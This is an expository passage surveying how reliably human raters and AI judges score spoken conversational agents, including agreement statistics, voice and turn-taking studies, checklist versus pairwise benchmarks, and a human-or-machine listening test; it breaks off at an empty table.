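PRISM also made it possible to compare these outside raters with the people who had held the conversations. The original participants' scores averaged 7.3 points below the new listeners' but differed from the new readers' by only 0.4 points. The gap with the listeners seems to come from reading the replies rather than from having taken part, since the original participants had also read them, and the new readers scored about 6 points below the new listeners. Similar averages don't show that participants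 and outsiders liked the same replies, because two people can both average 70 while disagreeing about every answer.

### Why the votes showed no agreement

For the slider scores, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.315 for audio and 0.228 for text, close to the single-rater ICCs. For the choices between A, B and a tie, it was 0.010 for audio and 0.031 for text, so the raters agreed little more often than they would by chance.

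Much of this comes from the labels, because "A" meant whichever reply came first and the order differed between raters. Suppose eight people all prefer the single fish fact. Four hear it first and choose A, while the other four hear it second and choose B. Although they agree completely, their labels split evenly, and alpha for a set of such pairs would be about −0.14. To measure agreement about replies, the tester first has to replace each A or B with the name of the reply it stood for.

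Broukhim and colleagues also calculated alpha counting a tie as halfway between the two replies. This gave 0.157 for audio and 0.217 for text. These values would be hard to reach if the labels still followed the playing order, so there was some agreement on choices, though it was low.

A published agreement figure can thus depend more on how someone coded the data than on what raters thought. It can also depend on how common each answer was. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether typed messages from simulated chatbot users sounded natural, with three raters for each message. For 82.1% of the messages, at least two of the three raters answered "natural", yet alpha was only 0.069. When most answers are "natural", raters will often agree by chance, which leaves little room for them to agree more often than that. Raters' standards also varied widely, with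 one calling 11.9% of the messages natural and another calling all of them natural.

Percentages from different studies are just as hard to compare. Broukhim and colleagues summarize earlier research on written preferences, in which two raters agreed 73 to 77% of the time on summaries and 63% of the time on whether chatbot answers were helpful and harmless. Those numbers depend on how different the paired texts were and on whether raters could declare a tie.

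### Other voices and a conversation heard aloud

The main experiment used one neutral voice for every reply, so Broukhim and colleagues repeated the listening test on 30 pairs with three other voices. Between 15 and 17 new listeners heard each one. The last column below applies PainterBench's rule to their results.

| How raters got the replies | Average gap when choosing a winner | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for 0.75 |
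|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 41.4 | 0.147 | 18 |
| Original Kokoro voice | 29.3 | 0.285 | 8 |
| Male Kokoro voice | 28.1 | 0.226 | 11 |
| Chatterbox | 36.7 | 0.266 | 9 |
| Qwen3-TTS "Serena" | 26.1 | 0.154 | 17 |

The Serena voice needed about twice as many raters as the original voice. Listeners rated its sound quality 18.5 points lower, and a voice that is unpleasant to follow may well make answers harder to compare. The panel sizes are very approximate because there were so few people and pairs. For example, the text figure comes from the same readers as in the main experiment, but their ICC was 0.147 on these 30 pairs instead of 0.241.

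Chatterbox was the most expressive voice, with nearly twice the pitch variation of the original, and its listeners' scores varied almost as much as readers' scores. A flat voice may make good and bad answers sound more alike. But Chatterbox also spoke much faster and came from different software, so the researchers treat expressiveness as only a possible cause.

A second follow-up played the earlier conversation aloud instead of showing it as text, which is closer to how people judge recordings of calls. Some listeners heard one voice for both the user and the chatbot, while others heard two voices. With two voices, the ICC for a single rater was 0.069, so a panel would need 41 raters to reach 0.75. The choice of pairs probably explains much of this low agreement, because on the same 30 pairs the original listeners reached only 0.173 and the readers 0.085. Even so, nine raters may be far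 too few when people have to keep a whole conversation in mind.

With one voice for both speakers, the ICC fell to 0.032, this time because ten of the 22 listeners gave nearly the same score to everything. The scores showed almost no difference between replies, and the faster half of the listeners did not distinguish between them at all. The slower half chose winners at about the same score gap as the original listeners. Listeners may have stopped paying attention because a conversation in a single voice is dull, or the researchers may have recruited an unusual group by chance. Koo and Li warn that an ICC can be low because the ratings barely vary rather than because raters contradict each other.

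### Exact and near agreement

On a five-point scale, testers can count how often two raters give the same grade or how often they come within one point of each other, and the two counts can suggest very different levels of agreement. In *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, an August 2026 audit of systems that alter a voice on request, for example to make it deeper, Zhou and Wu (2026) had ten listeners judge 45 recordings, with three listeners for each. Two listeners gave the same naturalness grade 31.9% of the time and came within one point 76.3% of the time.

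The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because two grades often fall within one point of each other by chance. Two people who pick grades from 1 to 5 evenly at random will match exactly 20% of the time and land within one point 52% of the time. Chance agreement is higher when grades cluster in the middle. If 40% of grades are 3s, 25% each are 2s and 4s, and 5% each are 1s and 5s, random grades in those proportions match exactly 29% of the time. They fall within one point 74% of the time, only slightly less often than the grades from Zhou and Wu's listeners.

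Near agreement still helps show how raters disagree. If many pairs of raters were three or four points apart, the voice would sound human to some people and robotic to others. A one-point difference may only mean that one listener rarely gives fives. But two modern voices can differ by only one point, so near agreement is of little help to a developer who wants to rank them.

Fewer options don't guarantee more agreement. In a second test, Zhou and Wu had listeners compare two versions of a recording, each chosen by a different selection method, and allowed ties. Exact agreement on naturalness was again 31.9%, while random answers in the same overall proportions would have matched 34% of the time. Listeners agreed much more often, 54.1% of the time, on which version stayed closer to the original in loudness. But chance agreement was 55%, because 70% of all answers favoured the same method.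 Listeners clearly preferred that method overall, but agreed no more than chance on which recordings were exceptions.

### Noise and taste

Two listeners may rate a voice differently because they like different voices or because one of them was distracted. We can't tell which from a single rating each, but we can if they hear the voice again and rate it a second time. Suppose Ana gives a breathy voice 8 out of 9 and Ben gives it 3. The difference is taste if both repeat their scores later, and noise if Ana's second score is 3 and Ben's is 8.

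In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) used this method with recordings of real people. Each listener rated every voice twice for one characteristic, such as age or friendliness. The researchers then divided the variation in scores into four parts: differences between voices that listeners agreed on, each listener's lasting preferences among the voices, how generous or strict each listener was overall, and inconsistency between a listener's two ratings of the same voice.

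For friendliness, personal taste mattered about as much as shared judgment, both in studio recordings of a German greeting and in short clips from English-language interviews. In the interview clips, taste mattered more than shared judgment for trustworthiness and attractiveness, but listeners mostly agreed on whether a voice sounded masculine or feminine. These results suggest that much of the disagreement about an agent's manner reflects real differences in taste. However, the voices were human, and because listeners repeated their ratings within minutes, the study can't show whether their preferences would be the same a week later.

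In the 30-pair subset of Broukhim and colleagues' data with the full breakdown, differences between replies made up 17% of the variation in listeners' scores, and differences in listeners' generosity made up 26%. The other 57% was some combination of taste and inconsistency, which can't be separated because each rater scored a reply only once. When people compare two replies, generosity matters less than its share suggests because a strict rater marks down both, but taste and inconsistency don't cancel in this way.

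If raters disagree because their ratings are noisy, better instructions, stricter attention checks or repeated ratings can help. If their tastes differ, repeated ratings from one listener only establish her own preference, and an average over many listeners may describe few of them well. If 60% of patients like a chatty receptionist and 40% can't stand her, a thousand more ratings will only confirm that split, and a clinic that relies on the average will annoy two callers in five. Playing a tenth of the pairs to the same listeners a second time, preferably on another day, would cost little and help the clinic tell noise from taste, and so decide whether to hire more raters or offer callers a second voice.

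## Scale ratings of recorded conversations and of turn-taking

Broukhim and colleagues' raters agreed very little when they had to keep a whole spoken conversation in mind, but that test covered only 30 pairs of replies. Meta has collected far more data, with ratings of 6,579 synthetic dialogues and 490 recordings of its staff talking to a full-duplex model. Two papers use these ratings to train automatic predictors. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the rating form and measures how much raters agreed. *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rating a whole conversation and rating only the agent's side.

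### The form and the two kinds of rating

A TTS system voiced both the user and the agent in the synthetic dialogues, which last 49 seconds on average. An average of 6.8 people rated each synthetic dialogue, and at least five rated each full-duplex recording. The rating form has seven items.

| Item | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Expressive intensity | How vivid or subdued the emotion sounds |
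| Expressive correctness | Whether the expression suits the words and the situation |
| Intonation | Pitch movement and stress |
| Non-speech sounds and fillers | How natural the breaths, pauses and "um"s are |
| Mispronunciation | Whether the speaker mispronounces anything (yes, no or not sure) |
| Pacing | Speed, pauses and timing |
| Human-likeness | How closely the speech resembles natural human conversation |

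All the items except mispronunciation use a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is supposed to mean better. This doesn't suit expressive intensity well, because a speaker can be too expressive, such as a receptionist who sounds excited about a cancelled appointment. The item on fillers is also hard to answer if the speaker never uses any.

Raters judged how human-like the exchange between the two speakers sounded in every synthetic dialogue. For 4,691 of these dialogues, they also judged the agent's side separately. For the full-duplex recordings, they judged only the agent's side. They heard both speakers in every case.

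If a caller has a stiff, synthetic voice and the agent answers her naturally, the conversation as a whole should get a low rating but the agent shouldn't. If the agent keeps talking over her, both ratings should fall. Ratings of the agent alone are more useful to a developer, who can't change how callers speak, but raters still need to hear the caller to judge the agent's timing and tone.

### What a split-half correlation of 0.53 means

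Shen and colleagues report split-half correlations for human-likeness of 0.533 for the synthetic dialogues and 0.532 for the full-duplex recordings. They call this strong agreement and treat these correlations as an upper bound on how closely an automatic predictor could match human raters.

It isn't a strict upper bound. The figure compares two half-panels of three or four people, whereas the researchers test their predictors against the average of the full panel, which is less noisy. Neither paper corrects for this. The calculations that follow apply the Spearman–Brown formula to the published correlation and are not Meta's own. For the full panel, the formula gives

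2 × 0.533 / (1 + 0.533) = 1.066 / 1.533, or about 0.70

If a second full panel rated the same dialogues, its averages should therefore correlate with the first panel's at about 0.70, which is "moderate" on Koo and Li's scale.

A predictor could in principle exceed 0.70, because that is the correlation between two noisy averages and a program's scores need not be noisy. A perfect predictor would always give the score that an enormous panel would give, and its correlation with the actual panel would be the square root of 0.70, or about 0.83. The same figures imply a reliability of about 0.25 for a single rater, close to what Broukhim and colleagues found for single replies.

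| Comparison on the synthetic dialogues | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One extra rater with the full panel | 0.42 |
| One half-panel with the other | 0.53 |
| The full panel with another full panel | 0.70 |
| A perfect predictor with the full panel | 0.83 |

These figures are approximate, partly because the number of raters varied between dialogues, but the error figures in GSRM support the same conclusion. The mean squared difference between the two half-panels' averages was 0.301. Two fairly simple predictors had lower errors against the full panel, 0.242 and 0.228, which would be impossible if the half-panel figures were real limits on prediction accuracy.

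The mean squared difference also helps explain why agreement was only moderate. It corresponds to a typical difference of about half a point between two half-panels. Together with the correlation, it implies that the dialogues' underlying scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, while the full panel's average has a typical error of nearly 0.3. The dialogues all came from one TTS system, so there was little difference between them for raters to agree on.

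### When nearly every call gets a high score

This problem is worse in a study of a customer-support agent at Salesforce, *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). Three people rated 152 full-duplex calls on eight five-point scales. They were better prepared than most raters, with written descriptions of grades 1, 3 and 5 and a calibration meeting before they started.

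The raters still hardly agreed. Rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the calls, was highest for audio quality during interruptions (0.27) and lowest for clarity of speech (0.01). Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, ranged from −0.29 to 0.12.

Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low correlations to ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The average score was 4.86 for how the agent handled accents and 4.47 for clarity of speech. When almost every call deserves a 5, the occasional 4 may depend more on the rater's mood than on the call. The same people also rated 57 deliberately damaged clips, with faults such as heavy noise or missing sound. Including these clips raised the rank correlation for audio clarity from 0.07 to 0.47, so the raters could evidently tell when a recording was bad.

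High scores can't fully explain the low agreement. Audio quality during interruptions averaged 3.05, in the middle of the scale, and alpha was still only 0.05. Some of this may be because raters differed in strictness, which alpha counts as disagreement. On clarity of speech, for example, one rater's average over all the calls and damaged clips was 3.74 and another's was 4.85. But rank correlation ignores strictness, so a value of 0.27 means that raters ranked the calls quite differently. Sayyad and colleagues also argue that the raters agreed on most calls in absolute terms, but the percentages they cite compare an AI judge with the raters' average, not the raters with each other.

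An average of 4.5 may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether calls are acceptable, but these ratings are of little help for finding the worst calls or comparing two good agents.

### Automatic predictors on whole conversations

Xu and colleagues' best predictor passes the audio through part of Whisper, a speech recognition model, and then through a small network that outputs a score. GSRM is a language model that takes in audio and writes reasons before giving its scores. To train it, Shen and colleagues measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel in the recordings, then had GPT-4o write explanations connecting the measurements to the human ratings.

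The table shows how the predictors' scores correlated with the raters' averages. NISQA and UTMOSv2 are older predictors that score one sentence at a time, so Xu and colleagues cut each conversation into utterances and averaged the scores.

| What people rated | NISQA | UTMOSv2 | Xu and colleagues' best | GSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, synthetic dialogues | −0.18 | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
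| Agent's side, synthetic dialogues | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.57 | not tested |
| Agent's side, full-duplex recordings | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The 0.57 is higher than the supposed upper bound of 0.533, but the two figures may describe different ratings. GSRM gives the same results for two comparison programs as Xu and colleagues' paper gives for whole-conversation ratings, so the 0.533 very probably describes whole-conversation ratings too. Neither paper gives a split-half correlation for the agent's side of the synthetic dialogues. People may well agree more when they judge only one speaker, in which case the correct upper bound for the 0.57 would be higher.

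On whole-conversation ratings, Xu and colleagues' best result of 0.48 is a little better than one extra rater would achieve (0.42) but well below a second panel (0.70). GSRM is roughly as good as one extra rater. Its result on the full-duplex recordings is more impressive, because they came from a different system and had real people as users, and GSRM had been trained on neither. Xu and colleagues' predictor did worse on them. Shen and colleagues describe GSRM's 0.47 as approaching human consistency. This is true of the consistency between half-panels, but 0.47 is still below the consistency between full panels, which is also about 0.70 for these recordings after Spearman–Brown correction.

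Adding the user's audio to the predictor's input raised the correlation with agent-side ratings from 0.55 to 0.57 on the synthetic dialogues. This small gain is consistent with raters judging the agent partly by how it responded to the user. On the full-duplex recordings, the user's audio made the predictions worse. Xu and colleagues think this is because the predictor was trained on synthetic users and then tested on real ones.

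A predictor that is unreliable on a single recording can still be useful in training, where many of its errors cancel out. Shen and colleagues used GSRM's scores as rewards to train a full-duplex model, then had five raters per prompt compare its replies with the original model's on 50 spoken prompts. By majority vote, the trained model sounded more natural on 82% of prompts and the original on 12%. Because there were so few prompts, the 95% interval for the 82% is wide, at about 69% to 90%. The replies were single turns, so the result doesn't show that whole conversations improved.

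### Why the older predictors had negative correlations

Girard and colleagues found that two automatic predictors tended to give higher scores to less human-like voices. NISQA and UTMOSv2 show the same pattern on Meta's synthetic dialogues. Scoring utterances separately removes all information about timing, but that alone would only move the correlations towards zero, without making them negative.

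Xu and colleagues suggest that the predictors give formal speech higher scores than chatty speech, whereas people find chatty speech more natural in a conversation. This is plausible, since the predictors were trained on ratings of separate sentences, where a clear, even reading tends to do well. "Yeah, no, um, Tuesday's fine" might get a low score as a separate sentence but a high one as a reply. The researchers didn't test this explanation, for example by comparing formal and chatty versions of the same dialogue. The correlations are also weak. One of −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings, so reversing the predictors' scores would not produce a good predictor.

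On the full-duplex recordings, the correlations turned positive. They were strongest when Xu and colleagues used the score of each recording's worst utterance instead of the average score (0.24 for NISQA and 0.31 for UTMOSv2). They think one badly garbled utterance lowered both the predictor's score and people's opinion of the whole conversation. The older predictors may therefore still help find broken audio.

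### Which items went with human-likeness

In an appendix, Shen and colleagues correlate the other six items with human-likeness. The correlations were strong for intonation and pacing, moderate for the two expression items, and weak for fillers and mispronunciation.

As in AI4Bharat's study, the same people gave the overall and detailed ratings, so some of this could be a halo effect, in which raters who like a voice also give it a high intonation score. There is some evidence that a halo effect doesn't account for all of it. When the researchers left pitch out of the measurements used to train GSRM, its correlation with human-likeness on the full-duplex recordings fell by more than 0.12, whereas leaving out loudness had much less effect. Because pitch is measured from the recording, a halo effect can't explain why it helps predict human-likeness.

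The weak correlation for mispronunciation may only mean that the TTS system rarely mispronounced a word. The coding may also have weakened the correlation. "Mispronounced" counts as 1, "not mispronounced" as 2 and "not sure" as 3, so unless the researchers removed the "not sure" answers, those answers counted as better than "not mispronounced".

Pacing covers both how fast the agent speaks and when it pauses. A low score could mean that the agent spoke too fast, paused mid-sentence, or perhaps waited too long to reply. A developer needs a separate question about timing to find out which.

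### Turn-taking, backchannels and interruptions

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation manage who speaks when. A reply typically begins about 0.2 seconds after the other person stops. That is too soon for the speaker to have waited for silence before thinking of an answer, so people must predict when a turn will end. A backchannel is a brief "mm-hmm" or "right" that shows attention without claiming the turn. Taking the floor means starting one's own turn, and an interruption is taking the floor while the other person is still talking.

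Good timing takes more than a short gap and no overlap. A patient who says "My insurance number is..." and goes quiet is probably looking for her card, and an agent that starts speaking after 0.2 seconds will annoy her. Backchannels normally overlap with the other person's speech. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) reports that people replied within a second to 78% of turns that called for an immediate answer, but to only 12% of those that invited reflection.

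Their annotators agreed closely on when a reply could acceptably begin, with an alpha of 0.84, far higher than for most ratings of speech. But the annotators also saw how the real person had responded, which probably made their answers more similar, and someone rating a speech agent has no real response to refer to.

### A scale that tells raters to ignore content and voice

In *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked listeners to rate an agent's turn-taking from 1 (completely unnatural, disruptive or inappropriate) to 5 ("completely natural and appropriate" for the agent's role). They instructed raters to "focus only on the turn-taking behaviors, not the content or the voice quality", and gave them a script of the dialogue and a sample of the agent's voice to show which speaker to judge.

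The role matters for turn-taking because a tutor should give a student time to think, while a negotiator can reasonably interrupt. The researchers tested three full-duplex models in six roles, with 25 dialogues per role and three raters per dialogue. The models were Moshi, PersonaPlex, and a version of PersonaPlex they had trained on dialogues with turn-taking suited to each role. The guidelines described the other speaker as human, but it was another copy of PersonaPlex.

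Moshi averaged 3.48, PersonaPlex 3.56 and the retrained version 3.69. The retrained version's lead over each of the others was statistically significant but small, and it varied by role. The retrained version scored 3.75 as a tutor, compared with 3.09 for Moshi, but Moshi scored slightly higher as an interviewer, with 3.68 against 3.56.

The results also roughly indicate whether raters ignored content. An AI judge read the transcripts and scored how well each model followed its instructions. All three did very badly at planning tasks, scoring between 1.40 and 2.04 out of 5, yet their turn-taking scores for those tasks were among the highest in the study, at 3.59 to 3.76. If content had strongly affected the turn-taking ratings, planning should have scored near the bottom. Moshi's tutoring result is less reassuring, because it scored 1.44 for following instructions and also got the lowest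 turn-taking score in the study. Its timing may have been poor in those conversations, or raters may have marked it down for tutoring badly.

To create the training dialogues, Kim and colleagues first asked 248 people to read a user's words a few at a time and choose whether the agent should keep listening, give a backchannel or take the floor. They had the agent take the floor about 5 percentage points more often in competitive settings such as negotiation than in cooperative ones such as tutoring, and give backchannels about 5 points less often.

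The instructions may have contributed to that difference. They told participants whether each setting was cooperative or competitive. Their only example of a backchannel came from a cooperative conversation, and their only example specific to a competitive one was an interruption. The participants were also reading, so they could not hear pauses or tone of voice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people might choose differently if they heard the speaker.

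### The human check in Full-Duplex-Bench-v2

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) defines turn-taking more broadly. In its test, an automated examiner talks with a speech agent to complete a task such as booking a table. An AI judge reads a time-stamped transcript and scores the agent. The top grade for turn-taking requires smooth flow with few overlaps or awkward pauses, and also "contextually appropriate responses". A grade of 2 can result from interruptions or from misrecognized words. An agent with perfect timing could therefore get a low turn-taking score if it often misrecognizes what the examiner says.

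To check the AI judge, the researchers had people score 120 of the sessions. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.61 for turn-taking. For the other four measures, it ranged from 0.59 for handling corrections to 0.69 for safety.

Lin and colleagues don't report how well the human raters agreed with each other, so it is hard to know whether 0.61 is good. The judge would be nearly as good as a human panel if a second group of people had reached only 0.65, but much worse if they had reached 0.90. The researchers attribute the moderate figure for turn-taking to the subjectivity of timing "even among human raters", but they give no data on this, and handling corrections had a lower correlation. They also don't say whether the raters listened to the recordings or read the same transcripts as the judge. If the raters only read transcripts, the check can't show whether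 the scores match what a conversation sounds like.

### Can listeners isolate timing?

In *TurnNat*, Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of turn-taking by altering only the turn-taking in recorded conversations between two people. They cut out clips of 20 to 25 seconds and made an altered copy of each. In some copies, a reply came 1.2 to 2 seconds later than in the original. In others, it came 1.2 to 2.5 seconds earlier and overlapped with the other speaker. In the rest, they removed replies, inserted turns where the original speaker had carried on, or added two or three backchannels.

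Three native English speakers chose the clip with more natural turn-taking in each of 150 pairs. They also rated every clip from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for artifacts (audible faults). In the table, a positive naturalness gap means the original sounded more natural, and a positive artifact gap means the altered copy seemed to have more faults.

| Change to the timing | Chose the original | Naturalness gap | Artifact gap |
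|---|---|---|---|
| Late reply | 76% | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Early reply | 68% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Reply removed | 73% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Turn inserted | 66% | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Extra backchannels | 68% | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| All | 70% | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Listeners noticed worse turn-taking but not worse sound when replies were late or there were extra backchannels, so they seem able to judge these kinds of timing separately from sound quality. For early replies, the gaps in the turn-taking and sound-quality ratings are almost the same. Moving a reply may have left audible traces of editing, or listeners may have heard two people talking at once and described it as a fault in the recording. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Developers therefore can't assume that low sound-quality scores for an agent that interrupts a lot reflect a problem with the sound itself.

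Even with changes of more than a second, listeners chose the altered clip 30% of the time. The majority of three listeners chose the original in 78% of pairs, as expected if each listener independently had a 70% chance of being right on every pair (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78). The mistakes therefore seem to have been spread across the pairs rather than concentrated in a few where the change was inaudible. If so, a majority of nine listeners would be right about 90% of the time. Real agents may differ by much less than a second, however, and detecting smaller differences would require larger panels.

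Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic score for turn-taking. They trained a program on natural conversations to predict who will be speaking over the next two seconds, and a conversation scores lower when it differs greatly from the predictions. Across 1,000 pairs of an original conversation and its altered copy, the original scored higher 88% of the time. The figure fell to 68% when the researchers compared originals with altered copies of other conversations. Some ordinary conversations are less predictable than others, and two agents never have exactly the same conversation, so the score is better suited to comparing versions of one recording than to ranking agents.

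## Dialogues judged in pairs, by checklist, and as human or machine

A developer can't tell from a score of 3.5 out of 5 what an agent did wrong in a conversation. One remedy is to replace the scale with a checklist of yes-or-no questions for raters. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same spoken dialogues for a checklist and for pairwise comparison, so its results show how much a ranking depends on the method.

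### One barbecue, two tasks

The benchmark has 270 short dialogues in nine everyday settings, such as family life, health and customer service. Native English speakers recorded the user's side. A third of the dialogues test whether an agent follows the meaning, a third whether it handles tone of voice, and a third whether it copes with background sounds or several speakers.

In one dialogue, a user wants help inviting her family to a barbecue, then starts to worry about the weather. In the tone-of-voice version she sighs and sounds low, and in the background-sound version there is a clap of thunder.

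For the pairwise task, raters read which ability was being tested, heard the user and two anonymous agents, then picked the better agent for that ability and explained why. For the barbecue dialogue, the question was roughly "Which agent better understands what the user means by words such as 'it' and 'them'?" For the checklist task, raters heard one agent at a time and answered seven to nine yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent took "them" in the second turn to mean the family from the first. General items, such as whether the reply was grammatical, applied to every dialogue. An AI model wrote the most specific items, and annotators checked them. An agent's checklist score is the percentage of items it passed.

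The raters were students with good English listening scores and online workers. Du and colleagues kept 1,602 of 1,912 pairwise choices and 1,599 of 2,160 completed checklists. The table gives the results for ten agents from May 2025 and for recordings of people answering the same users.

| Who replied | Elo score from pairwise choices | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-Chat | 1,049 | 71.9 |
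| Doubao | 1,037 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 1,034 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 1,030 | 77.4 |
| People | 1,006 | 63.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 1,001 | 70.8 |
| VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla | 993 | 68.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 983 | 55.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 973 | 55.2 |
| Moshi | 956 | 37.3 |
| AnyGPT | 938 | 32.8 |

### Where the two rankings differ

The two columns rank the ten agents very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but much of that comes from the weak agents at the bottom, which lose under any method. Among the top four, only Doubao, in second place, has the same rank under both methods. Those four are within 19 Elo points of each other, on a few hundred votes each, so their order could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues warn that only large gaps are reliable.

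The correlation also depends on what the dialogues tested. It is 0.93 for meaning, 0.83 for tone of voice and 0.73 for background sound. On background sound, GLM-4-Voice came second of the ten agents by checklist but sixth in the pairwise comparison.

Some of the differences come from how Du and colleagues calculated the Elo scores. They started every agent at 1,000 and updated its score after each vote, by about two points when the agents were evenly matched. An agent with few votes therefore stays near 1,000 however badly it does. In the full results for meaning, SpeechGPT 2.0-preview has 989 points from six votes, about what six straight losses would produce, while Moshi has 959 from 47 votes. By checklist, SpeechGPT scored 3 and Moshi scored 35, so the clearly worse agent has the higher Elo score. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes together would not have this problem.

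A better check is whether one person's answers agree across the two tasks. Du and colleagues took cases where the same rater had done both, and compared the reply the rater chose with the one that passed more items on that rater's checklist, leaving out ties. Agreement was 0.59, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does. If each side won about half the time, the choice and the checklist matched in about 80% of cases, and in the other 20% raters chose the reply that did worse on their own checklists.

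The real gap between checklists and preferences is probably wider than the measured one. Raters had to judge the agents on one named ability, not say which they would prefer to talk to. The researchers also filtered out votes whose written explanations relied on something irrelevant to that ability, such as how natural an accent sounded, and a checklist would fail to predict those votes.

Du and colleagues describe agreement between raters as moderate for the checklists and strong overall for the pairwise choices. The lower agreement on the checklists is surprising, because yes-or-no items are supposed to leave less room for opinion. But many of the items still need a judgment, such as whether a reply was "empathetic".

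### What a checklist finds and what it misses

Unlike Elo scores, checklist scores can show that every agent is bad at something. The agents averaged 68 for meaning, 63 for tone of voice and 53 for background sound. The items differ between the three categories, but the people in the recordings scored between 61 and 64 on all of them, so the agents seem to be particularly weak on background sound rather than facing harder items there. A developer can look up which items the agents failed.

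A checklist can also be applied turn by turn. Du and colleagues used GPT-4o Realtime as the judge and found that most agents did worse in the second turn and that several recovered in the third. The later replies also contained more unnecessary words. A caller might well have noticed this, but a single vote on the whole dialogue would not show when it started.

A checklist's weakness is that it scores a reply only on the items someone thought to include. In the version of the barbecue where the user sounds low, the nine items include whether the agent noticed her change of mood and whether it avoided overly cheerful language, but none is directly about how the agent's own voice sounded. An agent could say kind, well-chosen words in an impersonal voice and pass nearly every item, while a listener comparing two agents would notice the problem at once. This may be why Step-Audio-Chat came first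 on tone of voice in the pairwise test but fifth of the ten agents by checklist, although luck could also explain it.

Items also count equally, though few listeners would weigh them that way. An agent loses no more marks for getting the day of the barbecue wrong than for a slip of grammar. When several items cover the same thing, one mistake can count several times. In the thunder version, all five of the specific items concern the weather, so an agent that misses the thunder can lose most of its marks.

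Human speakers scored worse on the checklist than in the pairwise test, where they beat six of the ten agents. Perhaps their replies covered fewer of the listed points but were more pleasant to hear. A developer could look for other reasons for raters' preferences that the checklist misses by reading the explanations raters gave when their pairwise choice and checklist disagreed, then add the common ones to the list.

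### AI judges beside human raters

Du and colleagues also gave both tasks to AI models. The AI judges differed most clearly from human raters in how they ranked people's replies. In the pairwise test, human raters placed people fifth of eleven, while GPT-4o Realtime placed them tenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro ninth and Qwen-Omni-Turbo last. A developer who relied on these judges would steer agents away from how people talk.

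The judges were worst at ranking agents on background sound. When Gemini compared pairs of recordings, its ranking had a correlation of 0.04 with the human ranking. Giving it transcripts with the sounds written in raised this to 0.52. With the checklist, the correlation was 0.74 for recordings and 0.87 for transcripts, so most of Gemini's improvement came from using a checklist. Du and colleagues illustrate the benefit of transcripts by contrasting near-zero correlations for pairs of recordings with figures near 0.9 for transcripts, but those high figures come from checklists rather than pairs.

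Claude Sonnet 4 worked only from annotated transcripts, and its ranking for tone of voice had a correlation of 0.89 with the human checklist ranking. This high correlation suggests that the checklist mostly measured things a person could learn from reading the transcripts.

Du and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that AI judges are more biased towards long replies than people are. People chose the longer reply 56.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GPT-4o Realtime, 58.6% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 52.0% for Gemini. The first three figures are within the margin of error of each other, and some longer replies may have deserved to win. The evidence on order is better, since Gemini chose the reply in the top position 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant bias, while people showed no clear preference.

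In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) report much better results for ranking whole systems. They gave 13 systems 82 spoken instructions that depended on delivery, such as counting down from ten and speeding up towards zero. Four people from the research group and its collaborators made 508 pairwise judgments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs. This rose to 0.91 when three copies of the model separately judged the words, the delivery and the sound quality, then took a majority vote. With only 13 systems, the true value of the higher correlation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.97.

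The same study found that a model could be a very poor judge of single clips. When asked which of two clips had faster speech, GPT-4o-Audio was right 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. People were right 77.8% of the time. In 49.2% of pairs, the model chose the second clip whichever order they were played in. Joining the clips into one recording and adding four worked examples raised its accuracy only to 55.3%.

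These findings are compatible because a judge's random errors average out over many votes, although a bias that favours one system does not. Manakul and colleagues found that AI judges tended to prefer the longer of two replies that people had rated equal. This had little effect on the rankings because no system benefited consistently. It would affect them more if one of two closely matched agents usually gave longer replies.

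*AudioJudge* supports using AI judges to sort a mixed field of systems, but not to choose between two good ones. Other work from 2026 suggests the same. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), most human raters heard no difference in audible faults in 88% of comparisons, while Gemini called only 57% of the comparisons ties. A judge trained on human preferences matched the human figure for audible faults, but still picked winners too often on emotion and timing. Sayyad and colleagues treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as a fourth rater of customer-support calls, but their three human raters agreed too little to provide a firm standard for assessing it.

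### Can listeners tell that it's a machine?

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected judgments that could be marked right or wrong. Listeners heard a conversation of 20 to 60 seconds and decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine.

To make the dialogues, 28 people talked to nine agents in a recording studio. In many dialogues, the agent was told to play a part, such as the speaker's mother discussing a bad exam result, and not to mention that it was a machine. The researchers discarded any dialogue in which an agent revealed that it was one. They also evened out the pauses and removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, so slow replies did not count against an agent.

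The test mixed 144 of these dialogues with 142 between people and 144 in which TTS software voiced both speakers from a script. Li and colleagues put it online as a game with points for correct answers. By September 15, 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgments. The table shows how often they judged the second speaker to be human.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
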